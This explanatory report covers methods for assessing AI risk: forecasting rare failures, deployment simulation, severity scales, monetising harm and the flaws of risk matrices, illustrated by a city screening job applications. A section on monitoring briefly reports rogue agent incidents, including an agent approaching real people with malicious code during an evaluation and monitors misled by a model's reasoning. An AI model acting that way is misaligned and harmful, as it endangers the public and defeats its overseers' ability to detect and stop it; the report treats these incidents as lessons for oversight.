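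They then convert each probability into a score, using natural logarithms:

ψ = −ln(−ln p)

The score rises with p and spreads out the very small probabilities. Let S(ψ) be the share of queries that score above ψ. Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with record highs and lows, gives reasons to expect that for the highest scores the logarithm of this share falls along a straight line:

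ln S(ψ) = aψ + b

The researchers estimate a (a negative number) and b from the ten highest scores in the test. To find the score that only one query in n exceeds, they set S to 1/n and solve:

Q(n) = −(ln n + b) / a

Converting back gives the forecast for the riskiest of n queries, p = exp(−exp(−Q(n))).

If we write each probability as 1 in 10^k, each tenfold increase in the number of queries multiplies k by the same fraction. In the made-up example below, k falls from 8 to 6 within the test, so the fraction is three quarters, and the forecast applies that fraction to each further tenfold increase.

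| Number of CVs | Chance of an invented criminal record for the riskiest CV | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 in 100 million | Test |
| 1,000 | 1 in 1 million | Test |
| 10,000 | 1 in 32,000 | Forecast |
| 40,000 (one year) | 1 in 6,100 | Forecast |
| 100,000 | 1 in 2,400 | Forecast |

The same line, read in reverse, gives the share of queries above a chosen danger level. Here, about one CV in 260,000 would have a chance of failure of 1 in 1,000 or more. The researchers also estimate the aggregate risk, which is the chance of at least one failure across all n queries, by drawing many probabilities from the fitted distribution. This risk can be high even if no single query is especially dangerous, which matters when an attacker can keep trying.

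For the riskiest query, 72% of forecasts came within a factor of ten of the truth, but the average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, a factor of about 50. The other 28% must therefore have missed by a geometric average of 3,000 times or more. Forecasting 90,000 queries from 900 did better, with 86% within a factor of ten. The method clearly beat the obvious alternative of fitting a bell curve to all the scores, which underestimated the risk more than twice as often. For the share of queries above a danger level, the method's average error was a factor of 6 or 7, compared with at least 2,000 for the bell curve.

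These results come from Anthropic models that are now several generations old. The researchers extrapolated roughly a thousandfold at most, because they needed measured results to check their forecasts against. Forecasting from a thousand tests to a billion queries is a millionfold extrapolation, and nobody has checked whether the linear trend holds that far. The forecasts also have no error bars and assume that attackers do not learn from their failures.

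Work in 2026 has concentrated on measuring small probabilities with fewer samples. *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (2026) adapts methods from statistical physics and computational chemistry. One of these methods, which also features in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026), breaks a rare event into a chain of more likely ones. A one-in-a-million event might consist of six stages, each with a one-in-ten chance once the model has reached the stage before. A few hundred samples per stage are enough for a rough estimate, whereas direct sampling would need several million.

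*Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar method that works with half-written answers. It pauses the model at intervals and uses signals inside the model to sample more from the half-written answers that seem most likely to end badly. Each one carries a weight that corrects for the extra sampling. In the paper's safety-related experiments, this was more efficient and more reliable than direct sampling.

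Such estimates are also hard to score. If the true probability is one in ten million and a method gives an estimate of zero, the squared error is tiny, while the usual logarithmic penalty is infinite. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* proposes a score that stays finite and lets the user penalise underestimates more than overestimates, which is sensible for safety. All these methods make sampling more efficient, but none of them helps if the real inputs differ from the tested ones.

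### Replaying real use before release

OpenAI's deployment simulation addresses the mismatch between tests and real use by using past conversations instead of written test questions. Its researchers remove identifying information and have the new model write the next reply. They analysed about 1.3 million conversations from users who allow their data to be used for improving models. For categories whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the simulation predicted the direction of change 92% of the time. The models also classed conversations as tests about as often in the simulation as in real use, whereas the rate differed in traditional evaluations.

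The method was less useful in the nine categories where rates changed less. In six of them, it did no better than assuming the new rate would equal the old one. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026) separates two sources of error. Users may ask for different things after the release, and the replay may not reproduce the real environment, such as tools that remember earlier actions. To isolate the second source, the researchers replayed GPT-5.4's own traffic through GPT-5.4 and compared the result with what had actually happened.

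Tests still cannot rule out very rare failures. Even if all 1.3 million conversations had come from one model and none had gone wrong, the upper bound on its failure rate would be about 1 in 430,000, which would allow up to about 2,300 failures a day at a billion replies a day.

OpenAI acknowledges that outside evaluators generally cannot get such data, because real conversations are private. The city is better placed than most of them because it holds last year's 40,000 applications. Before it accepts a new version, it could run several thousand of these applications through both the current and new versions and have staff read the summaries that differ. It could also run the current version twice on the same CVs to see how much the output varies when nothing has changed.

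### Known rates, wide ranges and harms nobody has thought of

An assessor's remaining options depend on how much is known. For some harms, the probability is known well enough to give a single figure. Suppose staff check 10,000 real summaries from one version of the model and find 50 with false statements. The rate is then about 0.5%, with a 95% range of roughly 0.4% to 0.7%. Until the model version changes, the city can put that figure in the register, compare it with the threshold and plan how many second readings it will need.

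More often the probability is known only within wide bounds. The city estimates between fewer than 1 and 18 wrongful rejections a year, against a threshold of 2. The register should show the whole range and the assumptions behind it, because the middle of the range depends mostly on which cases happened to be sampled. The city could go ahead if even the top of the range were acceptable, and should stop if even the bottom were unacceptable. If the threshold falls within the range, as it does here, the city can test more or expose fewer people to the system.

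A limited release reduces the possible harm and lets the city gather evidence from real CVs and recruiters. If the city starts with one department that receives 2,000 applications a year, the worst case drops from 18 wrongful rejections to 0.9, which is within the threshold. The total drops because the system handles fewer applications, so each of those 2,000 applicants still faces the same risk as before.

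A limited rollout provides very little evidence about rare events. If a model invents a criminal record once in 100,000 applications, a department that handles 2,000 applications a year has a 98% chance of seeing no invented records in that year. The rule of three can help decide how fast to expand. It says that when no cases appear in n applications, the 95% upper limit on the rate is about 3/n, so a next stage k times as large could produce up to about 3k cases. After 2,000 applications with no invented records, expanding to 40,000 could therefore mean 60 of them, while doubling to 4,000 could mean 6.

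The city needs to set its monitoring triggers in advance, for the same reason that it fixes its threshold before seeing the estimate. Suppose it checks 2,000 summaries a quarter and expects 10 false ones. If it reassesses the system whenever it finds 17 or more, it will have a false alarm in about 3% of quarters and will detect a doubling of the error rate 78% of the time. A lower trigger would catch more real changes but also cause more false alarms. Some events should trigger a reassessment by themselves, such as a single invented criminal record or a new group of applicants. To detect unannounced updates, staff could run the same 200 CVs every morning and look for a shift in the scores.

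Capability growth can also make tests a poor guide to behaviour in use. UK AISI judged open internet access an acceptable risk with earlier models and says it did not revisit that judgement quickly enough.

Nobody can estimate the probability of a harm that nobody has thought of, but the city can still limit the damage any failure could do. If the system cannot reject applicants, send emails, open web pages or see more than one application at a time, many unexpected harms become impossible or at least small. UK AISI drew the same lesson from its incident. It now requires staff to justify internet access for each evaluation, and it holds that containment should not depend on how the model behaves.

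The city can also make unexpected failures easier to notice by letting applicants read the summaries the model writes about them. Sheahan's approach has a reasoning model search real conversations for signs in users' responses that something went wrong, including kinds of failure that nobody had listed. It would work badly here because applicants never see their summaries, so they can't respond to mistakes. If they did see them, 40,000 people with a strong interest in accuracy could check the system's work.

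### Whether monitoring comes too late

A critic could object that limited release and monitoring reveal harm only after it has happened and make the public test subjects. Recent incidents support this objection. *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (Forlini, 2026) reports that OpenAI rated two of its October cases as critical but did not discover or disclose them until months after they happened. UK AISI had no monitoring designed to watch the evaluation itself, and unusual network traffic set off its alarm on the last day of a four-day incident. Staff stopped everything within an hour of the alarm, but an agent had already approached real people, one of whom rejected the malicious code.

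Better monitors help only partly. UK AISI is building monitors that can block actions during an evaluation. OpenAI's *Misalignment monitoring* describes a service that reviews agents' reasoning and actions and can stop a conversation, but it warns that the service can miss problems and recommends human approval for consequential actions. Monitors that read a model's reasoning can also be misled by it. Anthropic concluded that its after-the-fact monitor would probably have missed one of its incidents because the model's faulty reasoning made the attack look legitimate.

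The objection applies much less to measures that take effect before anyone is hurt. Replaying old applications harms nobody, and neither does a false statement that a recruiter catches in time and reports. Limits on the system's actions work even if nobody is watching. A small first stage of release does put some people at risk, but the alternative is usually a full release with the same gaps in knowledge, or no release. Without a release, applicants still face whatever mistakes the recruiters already make.

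The objection is right about harm that nobody can undo, such as a death or a large leak of medical records. One case is already too many, so the assessor has to rely on limits or advise against the use. How much precaution to take is partly an ethical question. The city can reverse a wrongful rejection, but only until someone else has the job, so the timing of the checks matters. If posts usually fill within three weeks, the quarterly check of 2,000 summaries will find most errors too late to help the applicant. The city would do better to spread the same 2,000 checks across the quarter's working days.

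## Defining and rating severity

The city's register describes the severity of a wrongful rejection in words: the applicant loses a chance at a job and probably never learns why. This description is enough to understand the harm, but to decide whether it is worse than a leak of 500 CVs, the city has to break severity into parts and choose a scale.

### The parts of severity

Severity depends on how grave a harm is for one person, how many people it reaches, how long it lasts, whether anyone can undo it, and how vulnerable the people affected are. Some harms build up slowly, unlike the wrongful rejection of one applicant. Suppose the model gives slightly lower scores to applicants who mention a disability, and nobody notices for five years. Disabled people send 2,000 of the city's applications each year. Normally 10% would lead to an interview, but the lower scores cut this to 8%, so they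 lose 40 interviews a year, or 200 over the five years.

| Part | One applicant wrongly rejected | Disabled applicants ranked lower for five years |
|---|---|---|
| Gravity for one person | A lost chance at one job | A slightly lower chance with every application, and a lost interview in 200 cases |
| Reach | 1 person | 10,000 applications |
| Duration | Weeks or months, until the applicant finds similar work | Five years, plus any lasting effect on careers |
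| Reversibility | Easy until someone else has the job | The city can correct the scores but can't give back the years |
| Vulnerability | Varies, and is higher for someone out of work | Often high, because many have fewer other offers and the same people may lose out repeatedly |

It is easy to count the number of people affected twice, once under likelihood and again under severity. The register's likelihood entry, "20 applicants a year", already includes that number, so the severity entry should describe the harm to one applicant. For the biased scores, likelihood is the chance that the model is biased at all, so the severity entry should include all 200 lost interviews.

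Assessors can also count vulnerability twice. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) divides vulnerability into exposure (how much someone deals with or depends on AI systems) and sensitivity (how much harm they would suffer if something went wrong). A job applicant is more exposed if every employer in the region uses the same screening system, and more sensitive if they have no savings. An assessor who pictures someone without savings when rating gravity has already included sensitivity. It is cleaner to rate gravity for a typical applicant first and then adjust for people who would be harmed more.

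### Three kinds of scale

Money and deaths both have a true zero and equal steps, so the city can add or average amounts of either one, multiply them by a probability, or say that one loss is three times another. It can't add deaths to euros without deciding how many euros to count for each death.

Ordered categories, such as "minor", "serious" and "severe", only rank harms. The city can count the harms in each category and find the median category, but it shouldn't add or average them, even if the register numbers the categories from 1 to 5. Suppose one option causes two harms at level 3, and another causes one harm at level 1 and one at level 5. Both average 3. If the city renumbered the levels 1, 10, 100, 1,000 and 10,000, their order would stay the same, but the averages would be 100 and about 5,000. Gasiola and colleagues note that some scholars propose geometric spacing like this. Adding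 and averaging then become possible, but someone has to justify the spacing.

Written descriptions allow no arithmetic beyond counting how many harms fit each one, but they preserve details that a number would lose, such as an applicant never learning the reason for a decision. They also let a reader check whether a rating makes sense. A register can include a description and a category for every harm, and a sum of money where the loss is financial.

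### The scale in the 2026 Delphi study

Saeri and colleagues used a scale that mixes all three kinds. Theirs was a Delphi study, in which experts answer in rounds, see one another's anonymous answers and may revise their own. For each AI risk they knew about, the experts spread 100 percentage points over five levels of harm. MIT FutureTech, a research group at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, publishes the full scale, which covers ten kinds of harm. Four of them are shortened here:

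| Level | Physical harm | Financial loss | Differential treatment | Democratic norms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Negligible | At most minor injuries | Under $10,000 | At most noticeable bias | At most minor violations |
| Minor | Moderate to severe injuries, no deaths | $10,000 to $1 million | Clear to systemic discrimination | Election interference, widespread misinformation campaigns |
| Substantial | 1 to 99 casualties | $1 million to $100 million | Widespread to institutionalised discrimination | Systematic voter suppression, weakened institutions |
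| Severe | Mass casualties, up to 1 million | $100 million to $10 billion | Systemic oppression to apartheid-like conditions | Breakdown of institutions, authoritarian takeover |
| Catastrophic | Over 1 million deaths, or a threat to humanity's existence | $100 billion to over $10 trillion | Systemic oppression worldwide | Global democratic collapse or authoritarian lock-in |

As Saeri and colleagues acknowledge, a $50 billion loss fits no severity level, since "severe" ends at $10 billion and "catastrophic" starts at $100 billion. "Catastrophic" originally started at $10 billion, but pilot testing showed that this was too low, because some risks already cause more damage than that every year. The researchers then raised the floor of "catastrophic" without raising the ceiling of "severe". An expert who expected a $50 billion loss had to round up or down, and rounding up would have inflated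 the study's most prominent results, its probabilities of catastrophe. Extending "severe" to $100 billion would have closed the gap.

The time period is also ambiguous. The experts had to judge how likely each level of harm was over five years. A type of fraud that costs $20 billion a year falls into the gap if an expert counts one year's losses, but is catastrophic if they count all five years'.

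A bigger problem is that harms at the same level may not be equally bad. The kinds of harm come from a framework by the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a think tank at Georgetown University. *Adding Structure to AI Harm* (Hoffmann and Frase, 2023) introduced the framework but left severity for later work. *Scalable AI Incident Classification* (Mylius, 2025) used a version with five severity levels so that a language model could rate reported AI incidents. Mylius meant the levels to compare harms of the same kind and did not claim that they were equivalent across kinds. The Delphi study relies on that equivalence, because experts were told to use the highest level whenever a risk could cause several kinds of harm.

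Deaths and money are the easiest pair to test. The US Department of Transportation values a "statistical life" at $14.2 million. Such values reflect what people will pay to avoid small risks. If 100,000 people would each pay $142 to remove a 1 in 100,000 chance of dying, together they would pay $14.2 million to prevent one expected death. At that value, a million deaths equal $14.2 trillion, 142 times the financial loss at which "catastrophic" starts. Conversely, $100 billion equals about 7,000 deaths, which is only "severe" on the scale.

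"Severe" starts at about 100 deaths or $100 million, which implies $1 million per death, while "catastrophic" starts at a million deaths or $100 billion, which implies $100,000 per death. A value based on small everyday risks may not apply to a million deaths, but no other single value would make the scale consistent either.

There is no agreed monetary value for democratic institutions, but some of the pairings are hard to accept. The scale puts an authoritarian takeover at the same level as a $100 million loss, and rates election interference as "minor", like a $10,000 loss. Saeri and colleagues suggest that authoritarian lock-in might be closer to 100 million deaths than to 1 million, and think that agreeing on a better scale would take a separate Delphi study. They tested their scale with six experts and adjusted it. They argue that comparing 24 very different risks requires some common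 scale, and that they used the best one they could find. That is reasonable, but the scale supports rough comparisons at most.

The study also reports average severity, such as 3.49 out of 5. This average treats the steps between levels as equal, but in the money column each step is roughly a hundredfold increase. An even chance of a negligible or a catastrophic loss averages to level 3, or $1 million to $100 million, although the average loss would be at least $50 billion. The study also gives the probability of each of the five levels, which avoids this problem.

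The scale is too coarse for a city. Five years of lower scores for disabled applicants could count as "systemic" discrimination, which is minor on this scale, or "institutionalised" discrimination, which is substantial. A leak of personal data from all 40,000 applications would also be substantial, the same level as up to 99 deaths. The city could borrow the list of harms but should write its own levels.

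### Harms that are hard to see or trace

Hoffmann and Frase separate tangible harm, which an outsider can observe and verify, from intangible harm, which usually shows only in its effects. A broken arm is tangible, while a child's distress after watching a violent video is intangible, even if the child cries. The people who classified incidents for CSET disagreed more often about intangible harm. In one case, a Scottish football club's AI camera kept following a referee's bald head instead of the ball. Some would call this a disappointing broadcast, while others would say the referee or the fans suffered emotional distress.

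Severity ratings also vary. In spot checks by Mylius, the language model's rating differed from a human's by one or two levels in about 20% of incidents. They differed more often for harms defined in words than in numbers. In the money column, a two-level difference means the loss is larger or smaller by a factor of about 10,000.

Loss of privacy is a typical intangible harm because a leak of CVs may cost nobody any money. Gasiola and colleagues describe the harm as loss of control over one's life, fear of later misuse and a chilling effect on personal choices. For example, an applicant who suspects that the model infers health conditions may leave two years at a disability charity off their CV, and the recruiter will not know that anything is missing.

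Small harms spread over many people are also hard to see, because each person is affected too little to notice. A disabled applicant could not tell that their chance of an interview had dropped from 10% to 8%. The drop is obvious in the yearly totals, because the city would expect about 200 interviews and see 160. Chance alone would produce such a shortfall less than once in 500 years. The city could have found the bias after one year, but only if it had recorded disability (with safeguards, because this information is sensitive) and compared disabled applicants with similar non-disabled applicants.

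Scales that rate single incidents miss such harms, as incident databases do. For example, MIT's *AI Incident Tracker* now rates 13 kinds of harm but leaves out lost jobs. *The Mechanisms of AI Harm* (Hoffmann, 2025) also mentions AI's energy consumption and the effect on education of overreliance on AI.

Adding up small harms leaves out how they are spread across people. If every applicant spends 20 extra minutes rewriting a CV to suit the model, the total is about 13,000 hours, or eight years of full-time work. Few people would consider this as bad as one person losing eight years of work. Whether it matters who bears a harm is an ethical question, so it can't be answered by adding up hours.

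Effects on institutions are even harder to trace. If disabled people hear that the city rarely interviews them and stop applying, the city loses staff who know which of its offices a wheelchair user can't enter, and some residents may trust it less. *A Collaborative, Human-Centred Taxonomy of AI, Algorithmic, and Automation Harms* (2024) describes the difficulty of distinguishing a technology's primary, secondary and tertiary impacts. It adds that, without laws or reporting standards, developers and deployers have little incentive to admit harm publicly. The city could track complaints and the share of applications from disabled people. Both can change for other reasons, so a fall in applications would justify an investigation but wouldn't measure the severity of the harm.

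### Money as a common unit

Measuring harm in money would solve several of these problems, because an assessor could add unlike harms together and compare the total with the price of a safeguard. Courts already award money for intangible harm. *The General Court orders the Commission to pay damages to a visitor* (Court of Justice of the European Union, 2025) describes one such case, Bindl v Commission. A visitor to a European Commission page used a "Sign in with Facebook" link, which sent his IP address to Meta in the United States without the required safeguards. The General Court ordered the Commission to pay him €400 for the uncertainty about what happened to his data. At that rate, a leak of 40,000 applications would cost €16 million.

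Declining to put a monetary value on harm also has a drawback. In January 2026, the US Environmental Protection Agency stopped calculating the monetary value of the lives saved by limits on two air pollutants. The agency considered its past values too uncertain, according to Bloomberg Law's *EPA Clean Air Rules to No Longer Gauge Savings to Human Health* (2026). W. Kip Viscusi, a Vanderbilt law professor who helped develop the government's method of pricing health risks, described the change in Carrier Management (2026) as using a value of zero for expected lives saved. This objection is strong when the other side of the comparison is in dollars, because a reader who adds up the dollar amounts will treat a missing value as zero.

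However, these prices are weak evidence of severity. The €400 was the amount the visitor had claimed, and the court dismissed a separate €800 claim over access to information because it found no damage. Official values also change with policy, even when the harm stays the same. The US Consumer Product Safety Commission decided in 2024 to value children's lives at twice the adult figure, up to about $26 million, but returned to a single value in February 2026, according to PolicyRisk.

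Some harms can't sensibly be measured in money. Gasiola and colleagues call money "alien" to freedom of expression and to principles such as democracy, and the European Commission concluded in its impact assessment for the AI Act that it could not express effects on fundamental rights in money. Even when a loss is financial, its amount can be a misleading measure of severity. Measured by lost salary, wrongly rejecting an applicant for a €90,000 post is three times as bad as rejecting one for a €30,000 post, though the second applicant may need the job more. And if compensating disabled applicants costs less than correcting the model, leaving the bias in place is the better option when only money is counted.

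The city would do best to measure losses in money when they are already financial, such as legal fees and lost wages, and to rate other harms in ordered categories with a description. Where it has no figure, it should write "not valued" rather than leave the cell blank.

### Costing an event that has never happened

Past losses can't be used to estimate the cost of an unprecedented disaster. Carpenter, Douplitzky-Lunati and Purohit (2026), in *We Don’t Need to Wait for an AI Disaster*, propose copying an exercise that the US Treasury runs every year for terrorism insurance. Officials write one detailed attack scenario, and insurers estimate what it would cost them. Participation has been compulsory since 2017 for all but the smallest insurers.

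The scenario has to be specific. *Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues, 2025) reproduces one from the 2024 exercise, in which a car bomb explodes in Atlanta. The scenario specifies the street corner, the time of day, the amounts of radioactive caesium and explosive, and the wind direction. An insurer needs the wind direction to tell which of its customers' buildings the caesium would reach, so that it can look up its policies in that area and estimate property damage, lost business and claims for injured workers. It then works out how much it would pay itself and how much the government would cover. A third party adds up the insurers' answers and removes their names.

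In the 2026 scenario, which is more relevant to AI, terrorists explode a hijacked cargo plane over data centres in Virginia while malware disables a large cloud provider, which restores its service within a week. Modelled losses from an earlier scenario, an attack on nuclear power plants, exceeded $240 billion. These estimates of severity assume that the event happens, so they can be made without knowing how likely it is.

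Carpenter and colleagues argue that much of this would carry over to AI, because a cyberattack damages the same hospitals and banks whether or not an AI carried it out. Their argument is convincing for cyberattacks but less so for a loss of democratic institutions, which no insurer covers. They also concede that an AI disaster could be global and set off others, in which case a scenario about one place would not capture it. Insured losses can also fall well short of total losses. Sellers (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big* that Anthropic warned investors that a catastrophic AI incident could exceed the capacity of insurers.

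The method covers only disasters that somebody has imagined. *Dark Speculation* sorts events into those nobody has imagined, those somebody has imagined but nobody has seen, and those that have happened. Writing scenarios moves events out of the unimagined group. The paper recommends keeping the people who write the scenarios independent of those who estimate the losses.

The city can do the same on a small scale. Suppose that someone posts all 40,000 of last year's applications online, and the city finds out nine days later. The IT department estimates €300,000 for the investigation and repairs, and the recruitment office estimates €200,000 for letters and a helpline. If 5% of applicants each win €400, compensation adds €800,000, for a total of €1.3 million. If all of them do, the total is €16.5 million. The difference depends mostly on how many applicants claim successfully, which is a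 question for the city's lawyers. These totals cover only the city's costs, so the applicants' losses need a separate entry.

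## Combining likelihood and severity into one rating

Once the city has estimated the likelihood and severity of each risk, it has to decide which risks to deal with first. It can use any of several rules to combine the two estimates, but different rules can rank the same risks in opposite orders.

### Rules that rank the same risks differently

Expected harm is the sum, over all possible events, of each event's probability times its severity. Gasiola and colleagues, who call it expected risk, write it as:

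Expected harm = Σ P(E) × s(E)

E stands for an event, P(E) for its probability over the chosen period and s(E) for its severity. Multiplying the probability by the severity gives the average harm to the city if the same year could be repeated many times. Severity must therefore be measured on a scale that allows multiplication, such as money or the number of people affected.

A risk matrix requires only categories of likelihood and severity, and the assessor reads the rating from the cell where the two meet. Under a severity-first rule, the assessor sets a cutoff for severity and considers likelihood only for risks above it. A likelihood-first rule does the reverse.

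Suppose the city expects three risks next year and measures severity by the number of applicants wrongly rejected. The last column uses the Australian government's matrix, described below, with 5, 200 and 2,000 rejections rated as minor, moderate and major.

| Risk | Chance in the year | Applicants wrongly rejected | Expected harm | Matrix rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Routine misreadings of CVs | 95% | 5 | 4.75 | Medium |
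| An update that penalises career breaks | 10% | 200 | 20 | Medium |
| A fault that scrambles scores in a large hiring round | 0.5% | 2,000 | 10 | Medium |

The update has the highest expected harm, the scrambled scores are the most severe and the routine misreadings are the most likely, but the matrix gives all three the same rating. The city would never study the routine misreadings if it used a severity cutoff of 100 applicants, or the scrambled scores if it used a likelihood cutoff of 5%.

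Assessing severity first saves effort when probabilities are hard to estimate, because the city only has to estimate them for harms that would be serious. Gasiola and colleagues argue that the AI Act implicitly works this way. However, this approach excludes small harms, no matter how often they happen. Assessing likelihood first excludes unlikely harms even if they would be severe, which is worse for a new technology whose most serious failures may not have happened yet.

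Instead of a single number, the city can use an exceedance curve, which gives the chance that the year's total harm will be at least a given amount. If the three risks are independent, the city has a 96% chance of at least 5 wrongful rejections, a 10% chance of at least 200 and a 0.5% chance of at least 2,000. It can compare these with the chance it will accept at each level of harm. It can also calculate the expected total (34.75 rejections) from the curve, but it can't work out the curve from that total.

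*Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales* (Krisper, 2021) recommends replacing matrices with such curves. The assessor enters a range for each likelihood and severity, and a computer draws thousands of possible outcomes from those ranges. This takes more work than filling in a matrix, and someone has to decide whether the risks tend to occur together. For example, the curve above is wrong if the update that penalises career breaks could also scramble the scores.

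### One certain death or a small chance of 10,000

If one system is certain to kill one person and another has a 1 in 10,000 chance of killing 10,000 people, the expected harm is one death in both cases, so a rule based on expected harm would rate them equally. A rule that puts severity first would rate the second system as worse, while one that puts likelihood first would rate the certain death as worse.

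One reason to consider the first system worse is that the second will almost certainly kill nobody. Also, if the first system's victim is known in advance, that person bears the whole risk, whereas the second system might spread it over 10,000 people who each face a 1 in 10,000 chance of dying. On the other hand, 10,000 deaths at once could overwhelm hospitals or wipe out a town, and nobody could learn from the first few deaths in time to prevent the rest.

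A defender of expected harm can reply that the severity figure should include the wider damage. If losing a whole town is as bad as 15,000 separate deaths, the second system's expected harm rises to 1.5 and the two systems no longer tie. The defender can also point out that, across 100,000 independent choices of this kind, the certain option would kill 100,000 people and the gamble about the same number, in roughly ten disasters. This is a good argument for a body that makes many comparable decisions, but it is much weaker for a disaster so large that there would be no later decisions to average over. It also doesn't account for who bears the risk.

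Gasiola and colleagues describe a related problem: expected harm can class even an extreme harm as minimal if its probability is low enough. This is a serious problem in practice because low probabilities are so uncertain. Suppose the assessor is 90% confident that the chance of disaster is 1 in 10,000, but thinks there is a 10% chance that it is 1 in 100. The expected number of deaths is then 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 100, or 10.9, and 10 of them come from the less likely estimate. The tie depended on treating 1 in 10,000 as a known fact. For rare disasters, the assessor should therefore show which of the plausible probabilities contributes most to the result.

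### The Australian government's 5 by 5 matrix

Before anyone places a risk in a matrix, someone has to choose and define the categories on each axis and assign a rating to every cell. Australia's Digital Transformation Agency (DTA) has done this for the federal government, whose agencies have until 15 December 2026 to introduce impact assessments for the AI uses that the DTA's policy covers. The DTA published the following matrix as *Risk assessment for use of AI* and used the same one in a 2024 pilot of its assessment tool. The percentages come from the pilot's *Risk consequence rating advice*.

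| Likelihood | Insignificant | Minor | Moderate | Major | Severe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Almost certain (91% and above) | Medium | Medium | High | High | High |
| Likely (61–90%) | Medium | Medium | Medium | High | High |
| Possible (31–60%) | Low | Medium | Medium | High | High |
| Unlikely (5–30%) | Low | Low | Medium | Medium | High |
| Rare (less than 5%) | Low | Low | Low | Medium | Medium |

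An assessing officer rates eight kinds of risk, including unfair discrimination, loss of privacy and damage to public confidence, and has to explain each rating. The Digital Transformation Agency's *Risk consequence guidance table* describes five severity levels for each kind. For example, discrimination is "minor" if it occurs in limited instances and affects a small number of people, and "moderate" if it causes noticeable harm to certain individuals, communities or groups.

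The highest of the eight ratings becomes the overall rating. According to the Digital Transformation Agency's *Guidance for the AI impact assessment tool* (2025), the officer can recommend going ahead without a full assessment only if every risk is low. Otherwise, the agency has to complete a full assessment, change the system's scope or function until every risk is low, or drop the project.

The tool rates inherent risk, which the agency defines as the risk with only existing or standard controls in place. This is an improvement on the pilot, whose *Threshold assessment* told officers to take planned safeguards into account. A project could therefore get a low rating because of a safeguard that nobody had built yet.

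When officers are uncertain or disagree about a rating, they must choose the higher one. Suppose the city used the tool and thought there was a 20% chance that its model gives disabled applicants lower scores. A recruiter calls the harm minor, which would make the risk low, but an equality officer calls it moderate, which would make the risk medium. The city must then rate the risk medium and do more than note it. The rule is sensible for a first screening, because a rating that is too low can end the assessment, while one that is too high mostly wastes time.

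Using the highest rating any assessor gives is less suitable for deciding which risks to tackle first. It moves poorly understood risks up the list without showing that uncertainty is the reason. It also makes ratings depend on how many people take part. If each assessor has a 20% chance of overrating a medium risk as high, there is a 67% chance that at least one of five independent assessors will do so.

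The pilot's likelihood table also doesn't set a time period, only whether a risk will occur "within the foreseeable future". An invented criminal record is "rare" when rated for a single application but "possible" when rated over a year, so if the harm is minor, the risk is low on the first basis and medium on the second.

Taking the highest rating also means that eight medium ratings count the same as one. An agency can lower its rating by splitting a risk into several. Suppose the model has an independent 4% chance of being biased against each of ten groups. The chance of bias against at least one group is 34%, so a moderate harm entered as one risk gets a medium rating. If the officer enters each group separately, all ten risks are rare and the rating is low.

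### Cox's results

Cox (2008), in *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?*, showed that many faults of risk matrices come from the grid itself. One is poor resolution. A matrix can't rank two risks with the same rating, and when two risks have neighbouring ratings, the lower-rated one may be the greater risk. Cox found that typical matrices can correctly and unambiguously compare only a small fraction of randomly chosen pairs of risks, for example less than 10%.

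Range compression means that one rating covers risks of very different sizes. Talbot (2018), a risk practitioner who defends matrices, plots five hypothetical risks on a matrix that all rate as medium, although their expected losses range from $9,000 to $10 million.

Matrices can also rank the smaller of two risks higher. Many organisations number the categories and multiply the numbers. Suppose a likelihood of 1–10% is level 2 and 10–30% is level 3, while a loss of €1–10 million is severity level 3. A 9% chance of losing €9 million then scores 6, and an 11% chance of losing €2 million scores 9, although the expected loss is €810,000 in the first case and €220,000 in the second.

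| | Risk A | Risk B |
|---|---|---|
| Probability | 11% (level 3) | 9% (level 2) |
| Loss | €1.1 million (level 3) | €9 million (level 3) |
| Matrix score | 9 | 6 |
| Expected loss | €121,000 | €810,000 |

Risk A gets the higher score, though risk B has almost seven times the expected loss. Risk A is just above the bottom of its likelihood and severity bands, while risk B is near the top of its own. Krisper repeats an example from Cox, based on a US military standard. A leak of one ounce of fuel five times an hour, which adds up to 52.5 pounds a week, gets a medium rating, while a weekly leak of ten pounds gets a high one.

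These reversals follow from the shape of the cells, so better definitions can't remove them. If severity is on the horizontal axis and likelihood on the vertical one, risks with equal expected harm lie on a curve that slopes down to the right, because a more severe event has the same expected harm only if it is less likely. Cell borders are horizontal or vertical, so these curves cut through the cells.

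Eight to Late's *Cox's risk matrix theorem and its implications for project risk management* (2009) explains why a matrix needs at least three ratings to separate high risks from low ones reliably. If a high cell shares an edge with a low cell, the curve of equal risk through the middle of that edge passes through both. Part of the low cell lies above the curve and part of the high cell lies below it, so some risks rated low are larger than some rated high. A high cell in the bottom row or left column also causes errors, because its likelihoods or severities start near zero and some of its risks are therefore as small as those in the safest cell.

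Cox adds two conditions. A small increase in likelihood and severity shouldn't move a risk straight from low to high, and risks of equal size should share a rating as far as a grid allows. For evenly spaced scales and three ratings, only one 3 by 3 matrix and one 4 by 4 matrix meet all the conditions. In both, every cell in the bottom row and left column is low.

The Australian matrix has no high cell next to a low one, but it rates a rare and severe harm as medium. Its bands are uneven, so Cox's theorem doesn't strictly apply. For evenly spaced scales, the theorem implies that a matrix that follows expected harm has to rate every harm in the lowest likelihood band as low, even a catastrophe. A designer who wants to rate rare catastrophes higher has to accept some ratings that don't match expected harm.

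Even a medium rating can be far too low. In the Australian matrix, a 4% chance of 10,000 deaths gets a medium rating because its likelihood is "rare" and its impact is "severe". One certain death gets a high rating if assessors judge its impact to be at least "moderate". The expected number of deaths is 400 in the first case and 1 in the second.

### When a matrix does worse than chance

A matrix can do worse than a coin toss when likelihood and severity are negatively correlated, meaning that more severe risks tend to be less likely. Suppose a 2 by 2 matrix has scales from 0 to 1, and scores below 0.5 count as low. It rates a risk low if both scores are low, high if both are high, and medium otherwise. Suppose also that for every risk, likelihood equals 0.75 minus severity.

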